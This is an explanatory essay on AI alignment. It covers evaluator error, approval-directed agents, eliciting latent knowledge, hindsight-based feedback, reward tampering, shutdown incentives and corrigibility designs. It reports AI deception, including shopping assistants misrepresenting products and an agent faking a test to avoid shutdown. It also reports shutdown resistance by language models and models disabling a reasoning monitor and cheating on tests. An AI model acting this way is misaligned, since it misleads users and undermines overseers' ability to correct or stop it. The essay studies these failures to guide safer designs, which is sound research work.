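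The agent in this example is still useful because a wider search finds better plans, although the winner falls further short of the best plan available. The results are worse if the evaluator is less reliable. With an error of standard deviation *s*, the winner's expected true value is *m*/√(1 + *s*²) and its expected error is *s*² times as large. If *s* is 2, the best-scoring plan out of a million has a true value of about 2.2 and an error of about 8.7.

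The same arithmetic applies when an owner picks one of three goals in advance. The largest of three draws is 0.85 on average, so the expected error in the chosen goal's score is only 0.60.

### When large errors are more common than large values

The example assumes that large errors are as rare as large values. If both are normally distributed, a score of 7 is much more likely to come from a value and an error of about 3.5 each than from a single error of 7. The calculation changes if the errors have a heavy tail, meaning the probability of a large error falls more slowly than any exponential curve.

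Suppose that for any *x* of at least 1, the error exceeds *x* with probability 1/*x*². The top score now grows roughly in proportion to √*n*, and nearly all of it comes from a single large error. A plan with a high score *S* has an expected true value of only about 3/*S*, so the top-scoring plan's expected true value is about 0.3 with 100 plans, 0.03 with 10,000 and 0.003 with a million. The agent does worse the more plans it searches, and with a million it does hardly better than picking one at random.

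*Catastrophic Goodhart* (2024) analyses systems that maximise an imperfect reward but incur a penalty for departing from a base policy. It proves that if the error in the reward is heavy-tailed, some policies earn an arbitrarily high reward while their true value stays close to that of the base policy. It also proves that optimisation can raise the true value without limit if the error is light-tailed and independent of the true value.

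In a discussion titled *On the lethality of biased human reward ratings*, one participant argues that an approximate score is safe if it is roughly right everywhere, but dangerous if it is badly wrong anywhere. The first half is easy to prove. If no score is off by more than *ε*, the highest-scoring plan's true value is at most 2*ε* below the best available, because its score can be at most *ε* too high and the best plan's score at most *ε* too low. It is unclear whether human judgement is roughly right everywhere or badly wrong somewhere.

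The other participant gave a counterexample from their own life. At 20, they tried to maximise the number of pages they read each day, and moved to lighter books. Page count may have been a fair measure of the books they used to read, but once it became the target, it greatly overstated the value of the lighter ones.

People's judgements can also be far off even when no one is exploiting them. In another example from the discussion, a theme park visitor spends 95% of the day in queues, but the queues make up only about 30% of their memories of it. An agent that planned outings to get high scores from people afterwards would have little reason to shorten the queues.

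The worked example may also be too optimistic because it treats plans as random draws. An agent with a good model of the evaluator can predict the evaluator's mistakes and write a plan that exploits them. It could then find an error that a random search would almost never reach.

### Approval-directed agents

Paul Christiano proposed approval-directed agents, which choose actions by a hypothetical score. In *Approval directed agents*, the agent, Arthur, takes whichever action he expects the evaluator, Hugh, would rate highest after long thought.

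Christiano's case for this design starts from the fact that the actual Hugh doesn't have to rate anything, so the hypothetical Hugh can spend hours on each decision, with the help of assistants, powerful computers and hindsight.

This approach is limited because Arthur acts only on what looks good to both him and Hugh. In chess, Arthur would reject a brilliant move that Hugh would think was a blunder. To address this, Christiano proposes having Hugh rate smaller steps, such as which line of play Arthur should examine next. Hugh could judge billions of these hypothetically, and the system as a whole could play much better than Hugh does. Arthur could also help Hugh become a better overseer, or act as the overseer of a more capable successor.

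Christiano also expects mistakes to do less damage in this design. An agent with the wrong goal has reason to hide the mistake from its designers. If Hugh rates actions carelessly, Arthur just behaves carelessly, and people soon notice, unless Hugh also approves of actions that conceal the problem. Hugh has to judge only the next action, whereas someone who defines a goal for a powerful agent may have to judge the whole future. The design also commits people to very little in advance, because Arthur would change its own decision procedure if Hugh would rate that change highly.

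The results depend on how Hugh uses the rating scale. In Christiano's example, Arthur thinks that a bridge has a 1% chance of collapsing and that Hugh knows whether it will. If Hugh gives 1 to the best action and 0 to every other, driving across has an expected rating of 0.99 and a detour 0.01, so Arthur drives across. The ratings need to reflect the stakes. If Hugh would give 1 for a safe crossing, 0 for a collapse and 0.995 for a detour, Arthur takes the detour.

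Neither Hugh nor Arthur makes a factual mistake in the first version. Hugh correctly answers the question "Which action is best?", but a designer who wants Arthur to handle risk sensibly has to ask Hugh how much better that action is than the others.

### Should the search need approval too?

Christiano admits that Hugh, the human evaluator, might rate some actions highly because he doesn't understand them, and that Arthur, an agent that maximises Hugh's approval, might find and take those actions. Christiano replies that Arthur's internal decisions should be approval-directed as well. Arthur would then examine a plan because Hugh would approve of examining it, and Hugh would not approve of a search for plans that fool him.

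The worked example can test this reply. Suppose Hugh would let Arthur compare 100 ordinary plans but not search a million. With normal errors, the winner's expected error falls from 3.44 to 1.77, but so does its expected true value, so Arthur would have done better to search the million. With the heavy-tailed errors, the restriction raises the true value from 0.003 to 0.3, which is still poor. A smaller search therefore isn't enough. For the reply to work, Hugh's approval must lead Arthur towards plans that are good for reasons Hugh would endorse.

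That requires Hugh to recognise a bad search step, and he might mistake "Find out which statistics the overseer finds most convincing" for a sensible way to communicate. Small steps are easier to judge than whole plans, but Arthur still picks the highest-rated option at every step, so it can select for Hugh's errors.

Errors can also build up across steps. Christiano says approved steps lead to approved behaviour if Hugh is coherent, but people often aren't. A customer who agrees to ten small extras may end up with a car they would have refused at the start.

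A program cannot base every step on approval, because it has to carry out many operations just to work out what Hugh would approve of. Christiano accepts this, and says that such operations can come from the programmer or from simple rules that usually lead to approved results. But if a training process chooses those rules according to how highly Hugh rates the resulting actions, it may favor rules that lead to actions he mistakenly rates highly.

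Christiano raises a related concern about methods that search for an agent by testing its behaviour and ignoring how it works. These methods give the designer little control over the agent's internal decisions, and an agent that maximised approval in the tests might not do so elsewhere. His reply is therefore more convincing for a system whose designers specify how it searches than for a neural network trained as a whole. He thought the most important open question was probably whether anyone could realistically build an intelligent approval-directed agent without introducing goal-directed behaviour inside it.

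### Turner's argument against pursuing a high grade

In *Don't design agents which exploit adversarial inputs*, a 2022 essay with Garrett Baker, Alex Turner argues that designers should give up on agents whose main aim is a high grade. An adversarial input is one that causes a judge to make a serious mistake.

Turner compares two imaginary children whose mother wants them to work hard and behave well. One cares only about doing what the mother would evaluate as working hard and behaving well, while the other cares about actually doing those things. They act alike until the first child notices that the mother is attracted to the gym teacher and gives slightly better evaluations to plans involving the teacher. This child then works a little less and spends more time near the gym. With much greater intelligence, the child might discover that a strange series of scribbles on a blackboard would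 get a score of ten million instead of the usual eight or nine.

The second child can also make mistakes, but has no reason to look for the mother's mistakes. Turner argues that the first child learned exactly the aim the mother instilled, so the child's behaviour does not come from a failure of upbringing.

This argument also applies to hypothetical verdicts. Turner stresses that the judge need not exist, and that an agent that aims to do whatever Albert Einstein would have rated highly has the same problem. He also doesn't think that more thinking time would solve it. Even if the judges would study each plan for 5,000 years, there is probably some very long plan that would confuse them into stopping early and writing down a huge rating.

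Turner also rejects the hope that judging plans is easier than making them, which Leike and colleagues rely on for many tasks. He thinks this hope fails when the agent knows how the judge works and designs plans to defeat it. He notes that the difficulty is much the same whether the goal is human flourishing or planting flowers, which suggests to him that the design causes the problem, not the goal.

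He expects the problem to be mild when an approval-directed agent has few actions to choose from. When an action can be three paragraphs of English, there are far more options, and he expects a capable agent to find and exploit seriously misleading ones.

Critics raised several objections.

- Designers may fail to instil the right values directly. A child who learned to value difficult work might take harder and harder courses and get worse and worse marks. Turner concedes that an agent with bad values of its own would also be deadly.
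- The judge doesn't have to be perfect. It only has to be good enough that the agent cannot find and exploit its errors. It could examine the reasoning behind a plan as well as the plan, and refuse to let the agent become more capable until the judge had improved too.
- Good judgement is necessary in either case. If people reward an agent for a picture of a diamond because they mistake it for a real one, the agent may learn to value pictures of diamonds.
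- Considering only two or three plans doesn't make an agent safe, because something still has to select those plans from all the possible ones.

Turner replied that an agent with its own values can tolerate small flaws in them, but a single serious mistake by a judge can ruin everything if an agent is searching for such mistakes. His critics answered that a serious flaw in the agent's values would be just as bad, since the agent would pursue those values with all its ability.

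The critics are right that Turner's argument doesn't show which agent would be easier to build safely. But their objections don't show that a judge is safe just because the agent cannot influence it. Both sides agree that an agent pursuing a high grade will exploit any serious error it can find in the judge, whether the judge is real or hypothetical. They disagree about whether people can build a judge without such errors.

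### What is true and what a person would believe

Many of an evaluator's errors come from missing information, so one way to reduce them is to have the agent supply it. *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) explains why this is harder than it sounds.

"Eliciting Latent Knowledge" describes a hypothetical computer-controlled vault that protects a diamond. One part of the system predicts what the vault's camera will show after each possible sequence of actions. Another part predicts how people would judge that video, and the system carries out the sequence with the best predicted judgement. This judgement is a hypothetical verdict on a submitted plan.

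Suppose one plan keeps the diamond safe with probability 0.95, and the camera shows a diamond whenever it is safe. Another plan puts a photograph of the diamond in front of the camera, which then shows a diamond with probability 0.999, even if a thief has taken the real one. If people judge only by the video, they are more likely to approve the outcome of the second plan. More cameras might help, but Christiano and colleagues worry that a capable system could fool those too.

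However, the system must in some sense represent the photograph, or it could not have predicted the video so accurately. Christiano and colleagues therefore propose training an extra part of the system, the reporter, to answer questions such as "Is the diamond still there?" People can train it on simple cases where they are sure of the answer, and hope it also answers truthfully in harder ones.

Two different reporters would do equally well in the simple cases:

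- A truthful reporter works out what the system's internal representation implies about the diamond, and says that.
- A reporter that simulates a person works out what someone who saw the video would believe, and says that.

If the diamond is gone and the camera shows the photograph, the truthful reporter answers "no" and the other answers "yes". The "yes" is useless because the people watching the video already believed the diamond was there.

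Training may not favour truthful reporting, even though truthful reporting may seem the simpler rule. The system may represent the vault in terms of voltages and patterns of light, which a truthful reporter would have to translate into human concepts. If the system already has a good model of people, simulating one may take less extra work than this translation. Mistakes in the training answers also favour simulation. If people are wrong in 1% of the simple cases, a perfect simulation of them matches every training answer, while a truthful reporter disagrees with 1%. The theorem by Friedl and colleagues shows that feedback on behaviour cannot guarantee a truthful reporter even when all the training answers are right.

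An agent that pursues a hypothetical verdict needs an accurate simulation of the evaluator to predict that verdict. Using the same simulation to decide what to tell the evaluator is a mistake. A truthful report would change the evaluator's judgement of the photograph plan, but a report of what the evaluator would believe anyway leaves the original error in place.

### Showing the evaluator the consequences

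Another way to supply missing information is to show evaluators what a piece of advice leads to before they judge it. In *RLHS* (Reinforcement Learning from Hindsight Simulation), Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025; final version 2026) tested this with shopping assistants and similar chatbots.

An evaluator who rates a conversation as soon as it ends has to guess how things will turn out. Liang and colleagues call this expected result the foresight value. Because the guess depends on what the assistant has just said, the assistant can get a better rating by making the customer too optimistic. In their method, a separate model simulates the customer's decision and its outcome, and the evaluator rates the conversation after seeing both. The simulated outcome must not depend on the assistant's claims. A designer can ensure this by leaving the conversation out of the input used to simulate the outcome.

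In a causal influence diagram, this removes the chain from the assistant's claims through the evaluator's forecast to the rating. The assistant's advice still affects the customer's decision, which affects the outcome, which affects the rating. That chain is desirable because it rewards the assistant for helping the customer decide well.

#### The theorem

Liang and colleagues prove a result about how much hindsight an evaluator needs. Suppose the evaluator sees *N* steps of the future, the reward at each step lies in a range of width *w*, and each further step counts for a fraction *γ* of the one before. The part of the future that the evaluator does not see can then change the comparison between two conversations by at most

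*B* = *γ*^(*N* + 1) · *w* / (1 − *γ*).

Let *D* be the true difference in total reward between the two conversations. The theorem assumes an evaluator who follows the same kind of choice rule as in Christiano's 2017 experiments, with a number *β* for how reliably they choose the better option. The probability that they prefer the first conversation lies between

1 / (1 + *e*^(−*β*(*D* − *B*))) and 1 / (1 + *e*^(−*β*(*D* + *B*))).

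With *γ* = 0.9 and *w* = 1, the bound *B* is 9 if the evaluator sees no future steps, 3.1 if it sees 10 and 0.05 if it sees 50. With enough hindsight, the evaluator's choices get arbitrarily close to those of someone who saw the entire future. The theorem covers only the part of the future that the evaluator hasn't seen. It doesn't guarantee that a simulated outcome is accurate, or that the evaluator would notice everything important about a real one.

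#### The experiments

The main experiments took place in a simulated shop. Each customer had a requirement, such as a television with 8K resolution, and a choice of three products. The assistant could see the full specifications, but the customer had to ask about them. True utility was 0 if the customer bought nothing and −1 if the product did not meet the requirement. Otherwise it was the price of the cheapest suitable product divided by the price the customer paid. If the suitable televisions cost $1,438 and $1,860, buying the cheaper one gave a utility of 1 and buying the other gave 0.77.

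Liang and colleagues trained two small language models, Llama-2-7B and Llama-3-8B. A larger model, Llama-3.1-70B, played both the customer and the evaluator and simulated the outcomes. They collected 10,000 training comparisons for each task. In the partial-hindsight version, the evaluator learned only about the product the customer had chosen.

The table shows the results for Llama-2-7B. Offline training uses a stored set of comparisons, while online training also scores new answers as the model produces them. Satisfaction runs from −1 to 1.

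| Training method | What the evaluator saw | Satisfaction | True utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Offline | Conversation only | 0.95 | −0.51 |
| Offline | Conversation and simulated outcome | 0.35 | 0.18 |
| Online | Conversation only | 0.97 | −0.71 |
| Online | Conversation and simulated outcome | 0.41 | 0.18 |
| Online | As above, with the assistant's own model as simulator | 0.49 | 0.12 |

Assistants trained on immediate ratings learned to claim that products had features they lacked. Their customers gave near-maximum satisfaction ratings but would have been better off, on average, buying nothing. Training on hindsight ratings instead left customers better off on average than if they had bought nothing, even when the assistant's own, less accurate model served as the simulator. Restaurant recommendations and course advice showed the same pattern.

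Liang and colleagues then tested two versions of Llama-3-8B on 200 people. Participants rated the assistant right after deciding whether to buy, and again after buyers learned whether the product met their requirement.

| Measure | Trained on immediate ratings | Trained with hindsight |
|---|---|---|
| Immediate rating (1 to 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating in hindsight (1 to 5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| True utility | −0.16 | 0.43 |
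| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

The two assistants received nearly the same immediate ratings, although one was much more useful. This is good evidence that the harm from immediate ratings extends to real people, at least for simple purchases. However, the study used only ten shopping scenarios and prepared answers, and participants did not have to live with a bad purchase. The feedback used in training came from a language model. In a separate check, the model's preferences matched those of the majority of human participants in all ten scenarios.

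#### What hindsight leaves open

An assistant can still mislead by omission. In one of the paper's examples, a customer wanted the cheapest dishwasher with adjustable racks. Suitable models cost $770 and $950, but the assistant trained with partial hindsight mentioned only the $950 one, which the customer bought. The outcome showed that its racks were adjustable but not that a cheaper model existed, so the evaluator had no reason to mark the assistant down. The true utility was 0.81 instead of 1. Liang and colleagues also tried showing the evaluator all the relevant information, which would expose this omission, but in most real decisions nobody can find out how every rejected option would have turned out.

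The assistant can also get better ratings by exploiting the simulator's mistakes. Liang and colleagues argue that the assistant has no incentive to distort the simulation, because its statements cannot affect the simulator's errors. But its advice does affect what the customer buys, so if the simulator overrates one brand, the assistant can recommend that brand. An agent with a fixed evaluator can likewise choose plans that the evaluator overrates. The shop offered few opportunities for this, because a table listed the features of every product.

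Liang and colleagues expect better simulators to make the feedback more reliable, but note that a simple simulation may not be enough for long chains of cause and effect. Hindsight also helps only if the damage eventually becomes visible. In the vault example, an evaluator who watched another year of video would still see the photograph of the diamond.

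## What a hypothetical verdict leaves in place: tampering and real people

No one can consult a hypothetical evaluator, so a working system needs a program that simulates one, and the agent may be able to gain access to the computer that runs it. The agent also works among real people, who can stop it or refuse to help. Tying its goal to a hypothetical verdict doesn't by itself prevent the agent from tampering with the computer or deceiving those people.

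### The printed score and the verdict

Suppose a computer simulates an owner judging the agent's work and prints a score from 0 to 10. A signal-maximising agent tries to maximise the printed score. A verdict-maximising agent tries to do what the owner would score highest, and treats the printed score as evidence of that. The two behave alike until they gain access to the computer.

| What the agent does | What the owner would say | What the computer prints |
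|---|---|---|
| Cleans the rooms | 8 | 8 |
| Makes the program always print 10, then stands idle | 0 | 10 |

An agent that maximises the signal gains two points by breaking in, while an agent that maximises the verdict loses eight. The second agent is like a patient who wants to be well and so has no reason to cool the thermometer.

In a causal influence diagram, a chain of arrows runs from the signal-maximising agent's action to the computer, the printed score and the reward. The verdict-maximising agent uses the printout only as information, so the only reason it could have to influence the printout is to make it more informative. If a stranger had tampered with the computer, this agent would have reason to repair it.

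Everitt and colleagues use the term reward tampering for interference with the process that produces an agent's reward. An agent can alter the program that calculates the reward. For example, some versions of Super Mario have a bug that lets a player run arbitrary code by making certain moves, and a capable game-playing agent could use it to set its own score. An agent can also feed false information to an unaltered program. Mark Ring and Laurent Orseau (2011) imagined a "delusion box" that an agent builds to control everything its reward program sees.

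With a simulated evaluator, the false information could simply be a file edited to describe the owner as easy to please. The verdict-maximising agent gains nothing from this edit, because its goal refers to the real owner, not the person described in the file.

### Goals about the world

The distinction goes back at least to Daniel Dewey's *Learning What to Value* (2011), which argues that reinforcement learning can only define agents that aim to maximise expected reward, and that this aim doesn't match human goals. Dewey instead proposes an agent that is uncertain which utility function, or rule for scoring outcomes, it should follow. The agent scores each possible future by the utility functions that its experience in that future would support, as *Value learners & wireheading* explains.

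Dewey's design removes the reward signal, but the agent may still have a reason to influence what it learns. If its rule is to believe whatever is written on the sheet in the envelope, it will use the forged sheet to score any future in which it forged the sheet. The design avoids this only if its rule for learning from experience is uninfluenceable.

Another proposal modifies AIXI, a mathematical idealisation of a reinforcement learner with unlimited computing power. It replaces the sum of rewards with a utility function over the agent's whole sequence of actions and observations. *A utility maximizing varient of AIXI* objects that such a function still depends only on what the agent can see, so the agent would hack its own input. Everitt and colleagues offer a partial answer. Because the sequence includes the agent's actions, the function can withhold reward from an agent that built a delusion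 box. They show that a suitable function exists whenever some fixed policy reliably does the task, but the function may have to specify that policy, in which case the designer might as well program the policy directly.

A more practical idea, from Bill Hibbard, is to calculate the reward from the agent's beliefs about the world. In one of Everitt and colleagues' gridworlds, the agent can cover its view with pictures of diamonds. This raises a reward based on the image, but need not raise one based on the agent's beliefs, because the agent can later clear its view, and to predict what it will see then, it has to keep track of where the real diamonds are.

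The reward program must still read those beliefs correctly. One model might represent 90% confidence in the first of two possibilities as (0.9, 0.1), while its replacement represents the same belief as (0.1, 0.9). A program written for the old model would then reward the opposite behaviour. A verdict-maximising agent has the same problem if its goal refers to the part of its model that represents the owner.

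### Whether training can produce a verdict-maximising agent

As with the oracle's scorer, training can't distinguish a signal-maximising agent from a verdict-maximising one unless tampering occurs. If an agent tampers successfully, training reinforces the tampering. Training might still produce a verdict-maximising agent, but only because of how the system generalises, which the designer doesn't directly control.

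A designer has more control over an agent that plans explicitly. Its planner can predict each plan's outcome and score it with the current copy of the simulated owner. This week's copy would then score a plan to replace the simulation next week, so the replacement wouldn't raise the plan's score. Everitt and colleagues trace this method to Jürgen Schmidhuber's 2007 work on programs that can rewrite themselves.

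*Corrigibility Transformation* (Hudson, 2025) offers some protection if training produces an agent that values the reward number itself. The designer gives the reward after the agent has chosen an action but before the agent carries it out, so any tampering comes too late to change the reward for that action. Hudson proves that this removes the incentive to tamper for an agent that cares only about its next reward. An agent that also cares about later rewards could still gain by tampering now.

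A reward can be given before an action only if it doesn't depend on the action's actual results. A simulated verdict on a plan qualifies because the computer can score the plan before anyone carries it out. The score misses whatever the simulation fails to predict.

### Deceiving people who are not the evaluator

In the twin network, one chain of arrows still runs from the agent's action through the actual world to its reward. Real people are part of that world, and the agent may gain by influencing them even when it can't change the verdict.

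Suppose the hypothetical owner has chosen cleaning, at one point per room, and there are ten rooms. After the agent has cleaned two, a caretaker asks whether the cleaning fluid is damaging the carpets, which it is. If the agent says so, there is a 60% chance that the caretaker switches it off. The agent could instead fake a test result. This takes as long as cleaning one room, but lowers the chance of a shutdown to 10%. The expected rewards are:

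- for telling the truth, 0.6 × 2 + 0.4 × 10 = 5.2;
- for faking the test, 0.1 × 2 + 0.9 × 9 = 8.3.

The agent gains 3.1 points by deceiving the caretaker, even though the deception doesn't change the verdict. It could have a similar reason to deceive a supplier who might refuse to sell it more fluid, or a neighbour who might block the door.

A penalty for deception would have to exceed 3.1 points here, and the rule would have to count the fake as deception. In *Corrigibility*, Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues (2015) object that a penalty gives the agent a reason to look for ways to mislead people that fall outside the designer's definition of deception. They would rather build a system that never has a reason to look for them. A hypothetical owner who scores whole plans does better than a fixed rule, because the owner can object to a trick that nobody foresaw. But the owner has to notice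 the trick and disapprove of it, and some owners would approve of lying to the caretaker.

In 2024, Elliott Thornley proved a more general result, which *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (Thorstad, 2026) examines. Under six assumptions, an agent that prefers the outcome it expects if nobody presses its shutdown button will reliably try to prevent the press. One assumption is that the agent cares only about the results of interfering with the button, not about the interference itself.

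Thorstad replies that a request to shut down changes what the agent should expect. Someone who asks urgently has probably seen a danger, and an agent that cares about people's wishes would take that into account. The reply is good for an agent trying to satisfy the person making the request, but weaker for one tied to a hypothetical verdict. For that agent, the caretaker's alarm matters only if it is evidence about the goal the owner would have set or about how well the agent is achieving it.

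Thorstad also reviews an experiment by Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues, who gave 13 language models a list of mathematics problems and warned them partway through that asking for the next one would run a shutdown script. The three most capable models, all from 2025, avoided the shutdown and kept solving problems in 88% to 95% of runs. An instruction to allow the shutdown reduced this to 0% for GPT-5 and 2% for o3, but only to 72% for Grok 4. When researchers at Google DeepMind told three leading models exactly how to shut themselves down, the resistance disappeared, so some of it may have come from unclear instructions. Still, the experiment shows that a system can obstruct a shutdown even when its task is harmless and there is no verdict to manipulate.

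### When a real person objects

Tying the goal to a hypothetical verdict also changes what a real person's objection can do. Take the agent that can clean eight rooms or catalogue five books, and that puts the probability of its owner having written "rooms" in its absence at ¾. The real owner now comes home and asks for books. Suppose an owner who would have written "rooms" makes this request with probability 0.2, and one who would have written "books" with probability 0.8. The probability of "rooms" falls to

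(0.75 × 0.2) / (0.75 × 0.2 + 0.25 × 0.8) = 0.15 / 0.35, or about 43%.

Cleaning still has an expected reward of 0.43 × 8 = 3.4, and cataloguing 0.57 × 5 = 2.9. The agent keeps cleaning, even though it now thinks the owner would more likely have written "books". It has correctly weighed the request as evidence, but the owner has not got what they asked for.

The request can also leave the agent's estimate unchanged. Suppose the owner asks for books because the agent's vacuum cleaner is unbearably loud. Nobody would have heard it if the agent had never been switched on, and both kinds of owner are equally likely to complain about it, so the probability of "rooms" stays at ¾. People often correct a machine because of something they learned by watching it work, but the hypothetical owner never saw this one work. Everitt and colleagues acknowledge that an agent of this kind may ignore a real update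 that people would not have made under the default policy.

The hypothetical owner could write "do whatever I tell you later" on the sheet. That would restore the real owner's authority, but it would also restore the agent's reason to influence what the real owner says, as with the teacher's smiles.

Armstrong and colleagues note at the end of their 2020 paper that if people can modify a learning process while it runs, it will almost certainly be riggable, because the agent's conduct affects what people see and so what changes they make. To avoid this, designers must define a great deal rigorously in advance. In the example of the child choosing a career, this includes what counts as "asking" and who counts as a "parent".

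If real people can revise the goal, the agent has a reason to influence them, but if they can't, nobody can fix a badly chosen default policy or a faulty simulation of the owner once the agent is running. Armstrong and colleagues suggest looking for compromises that are "almost unriggable" but easier to specify and modify.

### Compensating rewards

One compromise gives real people control and adjusts the agent's utility to make up for whatever it loses when they use that control. *Utility indifference* (Armstrong, 2010) introduced this idea with the example of a person with a finger on a detonator, ready to destroy an AI that turns against people. A capable AI would take control of the detonator before turning against them. If it were indifferent to being blown up, it would have no reason to take the detonator, and people could still stop it.

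Let *u* be the agent's original score for an outcome in which the explosives go off. Armstrong replaces it with

*v* = *u* − *U*₁ + *U*₀,

where *U*₁ is the score the agent could expect at that point if the explosives go off, and *U*₀ the score it could expect if they don't. On average the corrected score is *U*₀ either way. People can apply the correction without understanding the agent's goal, since the formula needs only the expected scores. Armstrong (2015), in *Motivated Value Selection*, applies indifference to agents that would otherwise steer the learning of their own values.

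In the caretaker example, if the caretaker switched off an honest agent after two rooms, the agent would get 8 points in compensation, for a total of 10. An agent that faked the test would get 7, for a total of 9. With this compensation, the expected reward is 10 for telling the truth and 9 for faking the test, whatever the chance of a shutdown. The agent therefore tells the truth, but only because faking the test takes time. If faking took no time, both choices would be worth 10 and the agent would have no reason to prefer either.

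Armstrong and O'Rourke use the same method to switch the wristband robot from its reward at the entrance to its reward at the bar. A customer with a wristband is worth a point at the bar, so the correction deducts a point in advance. The robot can earn the point back by serving the drink but gains nothing by handing out extra wristbands.

They warn that the correction is unstable, because a robot that deleted it would neither gain nor lose expected reward. They propose deducting slightly less than the full point. With the example's numbers, the robot still judges customers by appearance as long as it keeps less than 1/297 of a point per wristband. Above that, giving wristbands to young-looking customers is worth the risk of a fine.

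Soares and colleagues prove that an agent with a compensating reward won't accept any loss in its ordinary task to change the chance that someone presses its shutdown button. They also find two serious faults in this approach.

The agent acts as if nobody will ever press the button, which can give it a reason to press the button itself. Suppose it gets 10 points if a coin lands heads and 0 if it lands tails. Just watching the coin is worth 5 points. But if the agent builds an arm that presses the button on tails, the button stays unpressed only if the coin lands heads. The compensation for a press is therefore 10 points, which makes building the arm worth 10 points too.

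The agent also has no reason to keep its shutdown working. Suppose it writes software for heavy machinery on a building site. If leaving out the code that stops the machines saves a second, the agent leaves it out, however much damage the machines would do after a shutdown. The compensation offsets that damage in the agent's score but does nothing to reduce the actual damage.

Jessica Taylor's 2016 proposal, causal indifference, addresses both faults. The agent evaluates its options as if someone had set the button from outside and left everything else unchanged. The coin is then equally likely to land heads or tails, so the arm is worth no more than watching. The agent also prepares for both settings of the button, so it has reason to write the code that stops the machines. But Carey and Everitt (2023), in *Human Control*, point out that the agent has no reason to keep people properly informed.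 In the caretaker example, it wouldn't waste time faking a test, but it also wouldn't mention the carpets unless someone asked.

Carey and Everitt therefore require three things of an agent: it obeys requests to shut down, it ensures that people ask for a shutdown whenever they would be better off with one, and shutting it down never leaves them worse off on average than a neutral baseline. They prove that people can expect to do at least as well as the baseline with any such agent. The second condition rules out deceiving the caretaker, but a designer needs a way to measure whether people know enough to ask.

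### Agents that accept correction

Everitt and colleagues propose combining a hypothetical verdict with a planner that ignores possible future changes to its goal. In the rocks-and-diamonds grid, an agent that scores plans by its present reward function and foresees a correction avoids the user and collects rocks. An agent that plans as if no correction will come has no reason to avoid the user, and it collects diamonds once the user has corrected it. In the combined design, the agent would plan for changes in what the hypothetical owner would say, but not for people replacing the whole procedure. If the procedure caused problems, people could replace it with a fixed goal, and the agent would have no reason to resist.

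Hudson's transformation works in a similar way and applies to nearly any goal, possibly including one tied to a hypothetical verdict. The designer lets the agent refuse a shutdown without penalty, so that deception is never a better way to avoid one than refusing. Each action then gets the score it would have if the agent refused, plus a small bonus if the agent accepts the shutdown.

| Action | Refuse a shutdown | Accept a shutdown |
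|---|---|---|
| Tell the caretaker the truth | 10 | 10 + bonus |
| Fake the test | 9 | 9 + bonus |

The agent does best by telling the truth and accepting the shutdown. Hudson proves that the transformation doesn't reduce performance before an update arrives. Like compensating rewards, the transformation discourages interference only if interfering has some downside for the agent.

Hudson tested the idea on three language models, using programming tasks that they could pass only by cheating. The researchers told the models that a monitor would read their reasoning and shut them down if it detected an intention to cheat. When the models had the ordinary goal of passing and knew they could disable the monitor, they disabled it 73% of the time. With the transformed goal, they did so 1% of the time, and attempts to disguise their reasoning fell from about 17% to 0.1%, but they still cheated 92%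 of the time.

The transformation thus made the models accept correction without improving their goal. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) proves that neither accepting correction nor benefiting people guarantees the other. Hudson's experiment gave the models the transformed goal in a prompt, and training them on it might give different results.

Thornley's approach has the agent compare only outcomes of equal length, so it doesn't prefer a longer run to a shorter one and has no reason to fake the test just to keep running. Thorstad objects that this can make the agent much less useful. In one example, an agent can finish after two steps or press a button that gives it three more steps and lets it collect extra coins. Carissa Cullen and colleagues trained agents to choose at random between such lengths, and such an agent would do this however many coins the longer run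 offered.

*The Veto Variable* (2026) still describes stable indifference to correction as an unsolved design problem. It notes that an earlier guarantee, by Orseau and Armstrong, covers only some learning algorithms and only the behaviour they approach in the long run. Hudson's proofs don't ensure that a trained network will adopt the transformed goal.

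## Influence on a verdict without a causal link

The agent's actions cannot affect a hypothetical verdict, but the verdict may still depend on what kind of agent is acting. Suppose the evaluator can predict how the agent would respond to each verdict and takes this into account. An agent that would respond differently would then have received a different verdict, even though it never did anything to her. This influence works through logical dependence, and none of the causal diagrams so far has an arrow for it.

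### The 2012 exchange

In *A formalization of indirect normativity*, Christiano (2012) proposed defining an AI's goal as whatever a simulated person would settle on after a very long period of reflection. He did not think this was an adequate solution to the problem of controlling AI, but to his knowledge it was the first precisely specified goal that would not obviously lead to terrible consequences.

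In this proposal, the simulated person's output defines a number that the agent tries to maximize. In an online discussion, Wei Dai asked whether the agent might use "acausal control", meaning influence without causation, to make the person write a definition that is easy to satisfy. Dai later considered this possibility a strong argument against the whole approach, whatever the simulated person was supposed to produce.

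Another participant replied that the agent cannot control a program that takes no input from it, so the simulation should take none. The people inside the simulation should also not run a copy of the agent, just as they should not run any other dangerous AI. The agent is supposed to control the number, but it must not control the researchers who define it.

The counter-reply was that capable researchers inside the simulation may decide to drop this precaution. Once they understand enough theory to do it safely, they might partly simulate the agent, or work out what it would do under each definition they are considering, because the value of a definition depends on what the agent does with it.

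### Logical dependence

*Functional Decision Theory* also uses its two calculators to distinguish logical dependence from causation and coincidence. If a scribe copies down the first calculator's display, her note depends causally on the calculator, because she would have written something else if the display had been different. If both calculators happen to be pink, that is only a coincidence, because the second would still be pink if the buyer of the first had chosen a green one.

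An evaluator who predicts an agent's behavior has to work out, at least roughly, what its decision procedure would output. Her prediction therefore depends on that procedure even if the agent has no causal effect on her, just as two calculators given the same sum show the same answer without affecting each other. Her mistakes weaken this dependence but do not remove it.

A diagram can show this if it includes the decision procedure as a separate item:

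- decision procedure → action → actual world → reward;
- decision procedure → evaluator's prediction → hypothetical verdict → reward.

The path test still rules out an instrumental control incentive, because no chain leads from the action to the hypothetical verdict. However, a chain does lead to the verdict from the decision procedure, so an agent that thinks of itself as choosing the procedure's output will see its choice as affecting the verdict.

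The proof that no policy can change the expected hypothetical verdict has the same gap. It assumes that the agent's policy has no bearing on which starting state is real. If the starting state includes an evaluator who has already worked out the policy, an agent may reject that assumption, and the proof then can't be used to predict what the agent will do.

### Three ways to count influence

Decision theories differ on what an agent should hold fixed when comparing its options. Let *V* be the reward, let *x* be what the agent has observed, and let *a* be an action.

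- Under causal decision theory, the agent maximises 𝔼(*V* | do(*a*), *x*). The operator do(*a*) sets the action to *a* and changes only what the action would cause.
- Under evidential decision theory, the agent maximises 𝔼(*V* | *a*, *x*), the reward it would expect on learning that it had taken action *a*. Anything the action is evidence about can make a difference.
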